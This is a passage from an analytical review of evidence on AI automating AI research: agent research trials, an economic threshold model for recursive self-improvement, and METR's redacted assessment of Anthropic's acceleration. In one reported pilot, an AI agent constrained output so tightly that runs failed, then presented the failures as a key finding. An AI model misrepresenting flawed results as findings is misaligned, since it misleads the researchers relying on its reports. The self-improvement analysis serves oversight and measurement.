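The agents did produce a few findings that interested Kirgis and colleagues. For example, training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, but the personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Before the study, twelve of its contributors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%. The contributors were too pessimistic about the engineering, since nine of the eleven who answered expected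 the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Better memory or a better program around the model might fix some of these failures, such as forgetting instructions, but it is harder to see what would make an agent abandon a poor approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding tool. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and found real data to work with, but still made no new contribution. The contributors disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or failure to revise an early belief.

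Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They have published the reviews and the logs that would not reveal an unpublished paper. A more basic weakness is that no human researcher attempted the questions in six days. The original authors spent months on their papers, so the test shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not that a person would have done better in the same time.

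Epoch AI's test is closer to everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement, and they were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

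In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code worked as intended, but the experiment's design and the interpretation of its results were wrong.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score roughly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results. A score of 82% can still save an employee a lot of work, but someone has to find and fix the other 18%. Epoch AI also mostly studies AI rather than building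 models, so the result only partly applies to a company like Anthropic.

None of these tests let the AI choose its own subject, as *rTaste* (2026) notes of TasteVal and several similar benchmarks. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the five resulting papers. Their average marks out of five were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. Muse Wonder would have accepted none of the papers for the main part of a conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers may misjudge novelty, so these marks are only a rough guide.

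Another test measures how often AI agrees with human researchers about which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate the proposals again. Baig and colleagues then used the ratings that the researchers felt sure about to build 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The test measures agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A model with unusual but excellent judgement would therefore score badly.

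### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains part of the difference. In August the AI company Prime Intellect ran various models on a version of the NanoGPT contest and measured how much of the gap between a starting program and the human record each could close. Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the shadow evaluations, closed 39%. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, closed 54% and 82%. The shadow evaluations might therefore go better with Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to use it, but Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

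A model's age can't explain everything, because the same model can do very well on one kind of task and poorly on another. Fable 5 came close to the human record in Prime Intellect's test but was only ten points better than guessing in Baig and colleagues' comparison. Its successor, Fable 5.2, leads the capability rankings but fell short in Epoch AI's test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also reports an early answer of "No" from another Epoch AI test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi quotes Anthropic's assessment that Mythos 5.2 overestimates how new minor variations on existing work are, although that finding came from biology exercises.

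These tasks differ mostly in whether the agent can tell that it is making progress. In the weak-to-strong project, every experiment returned a score on the measure the project aimed to improve, so an agent that chose a poor direction could see the score stay flat and try another. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score. They had AI reviews, but these listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents treated both as equally important.

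AI agents can fall short of human researchers even when they have a clear score to improve. Clark describes a benchmark in which agents train small language models to do better on standard tests. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that AI companies' researchers had trained.

The delay before feedback also matters, both for the agent at work and for training better ones. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so a single machine can score about a thousand attempts a day. A research direction that takes three months to test yields four results a year. Companies could avoid the wait by using records of past research, much as Anthropic did for its comparison of next steps. Each stored session shows what followed from the decisions made, but not what would have followed from different ones, so a judge still has to guess.

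AI reviewers might provide the missing feedback. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI can judge research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use those judgements to train AI to do better research. Their results can't show whether AI is the more reliable judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

Finally, the studies sample different parts of research. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of agents' contributions are biased towards successes, a bias that also applies to the NanoGPT records. Anthropic's 129 moments are biased towards human mistakes. The shadow evaluations used open-ended questions fit for a top conference, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is that open-ended.

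Anthropic's records suggest that much of its AI research and development is not led by AI. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the share that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude carried out a task from start to finish under supervision, though a person may still have decided that the task was worth doing.

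### Whether many experiments can replace judgement

If most AI research consists of tasks with a clear goal, a lack of judgement might not matter much. Anthropic and Clark both argue that ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, fix what breaks and repeat. They also vary the settings of existing experiments, which an agent can do without much insight by trying many different settings. Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but could probably still improve itself, though more slowly. He wrote this before AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians had posed that problem long before, and a computer can check the proof.

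The NanoGPT records partly support this argument. Training became 31 times as fast overall, and shallow and moderate ideas together made it about 21 times as fast, which is almost nine-tenths of the progress when measured in doublings. But many of the shallow improvements depended on deeper work elsewhere. One contributor cut the training time sharply by switching to a newly released library for a central part of the model, but the people who wrote the library had done the difficult work. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas invented in the contest. Contributors also relied more on invention as they caught up with published research, with only one invention among the first 20 records but a third of the later ones. A company at the front of the field likewise has fewer outside ideas to import.

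Trying many things also takes computing power. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes work in May that took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a powerful type of AI chip. The better of the two agents got training down to 2% fewer steps than the human baseline. Each run used little computing power because the model was tiny. An experiment on a model near the size of the largest ones can occupy thousands of chips for days.

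Many human attempts fail too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the $2,500 METR estimated for each 1% of speed-up covers about 16 hours of human work. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and learned that most of that time went into ideas that failed. Whether replacing judgement with more attempts is worthwhile therefore depends on how much each attempt costs.

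Suppose that an agent needs 35 tests for each success, as Karpathy's agent did when about 20 of its 700 changes helped. Suppose also that an expert needs only seven tests, a figure chosen for illustration, plus 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. Leaving out the cost of running the agent itself, each success costs:

| Cost of one test | Agent, 35 tests | Expert, 7 tests and 16 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
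| $10 | $350 | $2,470 |
| $100 | $3,500 | $3,100 |
| $10,000 | $350,000 | $72,400 |
| $1 million | $35 million | $7 million |

With these numbers, the agent is cheaper when a test costs less than about $86. Above that, the expert's better choices save more than the expert's time costs. Agents therefore need little judgement to speed up a small program, but they need more to test new designs at full scale. They could test on small models first, but the results may not hold for large ones.

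Extra tests also correct some mistakes better than others. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking helpful, about 35 will pass. Repeating those 35 tests would leave about two and add only 5% to the total number of tests. But repeating an experiment doesn't correct a flaw in its design. GPT-6 Astra could have run its pilot study a hundred times with the same limit on output and reached the same wrong conclusion. The agents in the shadow evaluations didn't run larger tests of the ideas they dropped, even though they had money left to do so.

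Sherburn's result suggests the opposite. If AI needs less than half as much compute as an expert to solve a given problem, letting it design experiments would get more research out of scarce chips. That would weaken the objection about compute wherever people can state the problem clearly, even if they still have to choose it. In a survey of its staff that OpenAI published in November, the median researcher was already willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

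Anthropic argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. People at OpenAI have begun to do so. Its research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total effort was still less than the people's. But Anthropic also reports that its employees, working with Claude, now generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. More agents would help carry out those projects, but people would still have to decide which ones should get computing power.

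## How strong the feedback must be to keep itself going

AI can speed up research by making human researchers faster, even if it doesn't choose its own questions. Whether progress keeps getting faster by itself depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues work out how large that contribution must be and compare it with the evidence available in September 2026.

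### Two feedback loops

The analysis starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, with algorithmic efficiency as the technology that researchers improve. As efficiency grew, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

In Jones's model, the rate at which researchers find improvements depends on how many researchers there are and on what they have already found. Past ideas can speed up research, because researchers build on them, or slow it down, because the easy ones have already been found. The net effect is measured by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency is 1% higher and the number of researchers stays the same.

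Suppose this elasticity is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, researchers add to it 1.41 times as fast. But the next doubling requires an addition twice as large, so it takes 1.41 times as long as the last one. Progress speeds up only if the elasticity exceeds 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

The second step adds the loop that runs through AI capability. Its strength is the product of its two links. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of new improvements by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together exceed one:

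(past ideas → new ideas) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → new ideas) > 1

If the first loop contributes 0.5 and the second 0.6, the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though neither loop is strong enough alone. The table shows what happens when the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Total strength of the loops | What happens to growth | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
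|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | It fades | 42 months |
| 1 | It stays steady | 12 months |
| 1.2 | It accelerates | 3.4 months |

The strengths can change as AI improves, so a total above one may produce only a temporary burst of growth. The condition also leaves out the extra chips and data that AI companies buy with their revenue, and these purchases would strengthen the feedback.

### Why full automation is neither enough nor necessary

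Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automating AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, whereas I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They call AI research automatable when AI can, by itself and at the same cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A company might still employ people at that point because regulation required it or the company was slow to reorganise. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, whoever does the work.

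If a fully automated laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and the returns to research (r) are below 1, its progress therefore slows, even though human labor no longer limits it.

Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work. If r is 1.6, research effort must grow by only 54% with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. AI assistants that raised research effort by 62% with each doubling would therefore accelerate progress, even if people still chose every project. The acceleration would last only as long as those people could keep up with the extra work.

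### The threshold in numbers

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The returns to research are again the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one widely used estimate, efficiency has tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio is therefore about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

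The 6.5 comes from comparing many models' capability scores with the computing power used to train them. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and each doubling adds about 4.5. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as doubling training compute.

That leaves the middle number, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

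Actual gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time disagreed on whether AI made engineers faster, so the calculation assumes no uplift at the start. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

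To meet the threshold, research effort must double at least once every 4.5 ECI points or so (ln 2 / 0.154, a calculation that is not in the paper). A fourfold uplift over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, a little over half the required rate. The 4.5 matches the number of points gained when efficiency doubles because, with returns to research of 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency does, or progress slows down.

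Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Multiplying the three estimates (1 × 0.087 × 6.5) gives 0.56, so each improvement leads to a second about 0.56 times as large, then a third about 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, they add up to about 2.3 times the first improvement. If companies kept adding people and chips at a constant rate, progress would speed up until it was about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, then stay at that speed.

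### How reliable the estimate is

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

If the gain per point has been rising, it could already have passed the threshold. If it had climbed steadily from zero to 17% over the 16 points, the average would still be about 9%, but the gain would have exceeded 15% over the last two points. Measuring the gain between two recent models would therefore be more informative than another average since early 2025.

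The fourfold uplift, however, is very likely too high. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and people can work much faster without producing much more value. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold from that survey. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers later polls of Anthropic's staff very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

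Research also needs experiments, so even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the gain in research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the number of experiments stays fixed, making people four times as productive raises research effort only by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain per ECI point then falls from 9% to 3%. Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's merged code that the productivity uplift is at least twofold, though some of his colleagues at METR dispute this. A twofold uplift would give about 4% per point before allowing for experiments.

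More recent self-reports are higher. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's newest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

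Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain from what companies spend. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much a 1% increase in their number would add to research effort. Earlier research implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of a model. At 35%, AI researchers would have to take up about half of the research budget for the gain to reach 15% per point. At 16%, the gain would fall just short of that even if they took up the whole budget.

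No company has published that share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows only that the share of research compute started at 1% or less, since it can't have ended above 100%. The figures for the value of an ECI point are also weak, because they combine two studies that used different tasks and older models.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ enough to change the conclusion. The next table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year and varies only efficiency growth.

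| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | ECI points within which research effort must double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training, used in the calibration | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.14 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | All of model development, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho | 2.10 | 9.4 |

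If research effort doubled every eight points, only Ho's estimate would put AI research above the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since companies began running large numbers of coding agents. If it also grew tenfold a year, the returns to research would be back at 1 and the threshold back at 4.5 points. Dividing the two growth rates also gives the right answer only while efficiency grows at a steady pace, so the method becomes less reliable as soon as progress accelerates.

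The 6.5 figure is better measured but still uncertain. It rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore gain fewer than 4.5 points from doubling algorithmic efficiency, and each point would then have to add more to research effort to keep the feedback going.

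The ECI may also be the wrong scale for skill at AI research. Claude models score higher on software engineering than their overall ECI would suggest, and lower on mathematics (Epoch AI, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, 2026). One extra ECI point could therefore mean a much larger gain in research skill for one model than for another.

Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% estimate suggests that the feedback had probably not passed the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. It is weak evidence about the end of 2026, when companies were using more capable models and running more agents.

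### Whether anyone would notice the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by treating improvements somewhat like infections. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect, and the outbreak grows if it exceeds one. Burtsev's version for AI research is

R = χa / σ

where a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that potential that gets through testing, review and training into the next model. The σ in the denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If human reviewers can check only half of the useful code that AI writes, χ is low however capable the AI is.

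The two conditions are nearly the same. When ability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, χa is the strength of the loop through capability, and σ is one minus the strength of the loop through past ideas. The 0.56 from the calibration is then an estimate of R. Burtsev's model adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. This delay doesn't change the threshold, but it slows the acceleration once R exceeds it.

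Because of this, AI research could cross the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate. Suppose R is 1.1, the delay is six months, and a small lead in capability would shrink at a rate of 50% a year without feedback. With feedback, the lead grows by only about 4% a year, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation in benchmark scores.

Fast progress can also occur below the threshold. More chips or more human researchers speed up development, but in the basic model they leave R unchanged, because research also gets harder more quickly. A company might therefore double its rate of progress and still be below the threshold. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next one.

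In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches one, yet feedback shortens the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21. In another, R rises modestly above one and falls back well before artificial general intelligence arrives, but the wait is still only 13 years. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

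Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's research through publications, hiring and shared tools. Neither passes the threshold alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. The calibration combines industry-wide growth rates with staff surveys from one company, so it can't separate the effect of a company's own research from the effect of other companies' research.

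Passing the threshold would not make progress infinitely fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capability reaching infinity in a finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this is harder to reach than most models suggest. The equations in those models let each improvement feed back immediately, but in practice a company has to build and train a new AI system first. If each cycle takes at least six months, at most four fit into two years, and capability stays finite however large each step is.

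Infinite growth would require the cycles to shrink towards zero length. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. Training a model and building a chip factory each take some minimum time, so the cycles would eventually stop shrinking. Growth could still be faster than exponential until then, and for some time afterwards if each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than the last.

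### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that they think companies could feasibly share in public.

| Data requested | What they would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Research staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth in human research labour, for which outsiders now use total headcounts |
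| Spending on experiment compute, by area of research and over time | How far a shortage of experiments holds research back |
| Spending on running AI for research | AI's share of research effort, for which no public figures exist |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does |
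| Randomised trials that compare more and less capable models | The gain in productivity from extra capability |
| Results of agents on real training problems, and the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams | What AI contributes without people and alongside them |
| Interviews with staff about where AI falls short | Which parts of research still depend on people |

Their priorities are efficiency growth inside companies, the split of research spending between inputs, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. The last would help most to estimate the gain per ECI point, for which they have almost no evidence.

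A pilot study has since come close to the randomised trial they want. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight active working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

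A 1.8-fold gain would pass the threshold only if the two models were less than about 3.8 ECI points apart (ln 1.8 / 0.154). The task also favours AI because the program's running time gives an immediate score, so a speed-up on such work probably exceeds the gain across a whole research programme. Repeating the trial with several tasks and each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising.

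Companies are reluctant to publish some of the other data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents for an assessment of the company completed in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Growth rates and spending shares would reveal less than the underlying records, and they are most of what the calculation needs.

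## Whether AI research has already sped up

The strength of the feedback is hard to estimate, but a simpler question is whether AI models now improve faster than they used to. METR gave the most detailed answer. It studied Anthropic's internal records between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Evidence from other companies and public records of discoveries is more mixed.

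### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster, and how much of any increase came from AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

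METR's team saw records of staffing, computing power and efficiency, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also held about fifteen interviews, according to METR's account, which Zvi quotes at length. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its conclusions are based on records and interviews.

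METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that a program or another model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion.

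The range of 1.3 to 3 is the team's judgement based on everything it saw, including evidence that isn't public. Part of that evidence is the growth of Anthropic's capability index (AECI), which METR estimates has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, as quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year roughly equals its progress over the two years before that.

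METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs kept getting larger, but if computing power grows by the same factor every year, it adds about the same number of points to the index every year. That can explain steady progress but not an increase in pace. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

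METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed such disagreements.

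The 80% refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help. The extra help would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 / 1.2). AI was already helping a little in 2024 and 2025, so its full effect would be somewhat larger.

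Most of this help comes from AI working as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If METR's estimate is right, the pace of progress doubled while people were still directing the research, so AI did not need good research judgement to speed it up greatly.

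METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next twelve months, such as limits on how much algorithms can improve or shortages of training compute, experiment compute or data. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Even if research meets no bottleneck at twice the old pace, a shortage of chips could still hold it back at much higher speeds. A doubled pace also does not show that the feedback has passed the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because feedback below the threshold can double the pace too.

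### How far the index supports the estimate

Any estimate of acceleration depends on how an index spaces its scores. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 129 the year after. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. Now suppose the problems only the newest model can solve are rated as harder than they are, and this model should have scored 121. It would still rank first, but the second gain would be only 1.1 times the first.

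METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it assumed the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for this, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of method or models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate also falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the company started from a higher level than the main analysis assumes and has accelerated less. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure. The public evidence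 doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. Suppose it gained 10 points a year then, when 13 would have been normal for a similar company. A later gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times its earlier pace but only about 1.5 times the normal pace. Some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal, which could have happened without AI assistance.

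The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

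METR dated both released and unreleased models using records of when each became available to most Anthropic employees. Dating released models by their launch and unreleased ones by their internal use would have placed the latest models too early on the timeline and made progress look faster than it was. With the models dated consistently, the newer ones make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, though three models in about four months is a short run from which to judge a trend.

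The index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, so its growth may overstate progress on less orderly work. Naam finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends had suggested. Fast growth on benchmarks can therefore coincide with slower growth in what people can safely delegate, though Anthropic has not published records detailed enough to make the same comparison for its own agents.

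METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. The index has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effect on real work. This makes it hard to correct the estimate just by lowering it to account for the bias towards checkable tasks.

Readers can't repeat the analysis. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together even when they had all of it. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them partly by saying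 that the details are commercially sensitive.

Readers who trust METR have more reason to accept a figure near two than the published index alone gives them. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal evidence seems to have changed some minds. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors, but an acceleration of two or more would also trigger safety commitments it had made.

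### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

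In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall effect above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

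In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had changed its position, stating in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already met it.

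The available measurements can't distinguish a speedup slightly below twofold from one slightly above. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and its baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an especially good year before AI contributed much, it could double its average pace without doubling the pace of that year. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

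### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

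The 88% is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because people also steer most of the research at Anthropic. The steady index is better evidence. It suggests either that Google DeepMind was getting less out of its AI systems than Anthropic was, or that the two indexes measure different things. Neither company has published enough internal data for outsiders to tell which.

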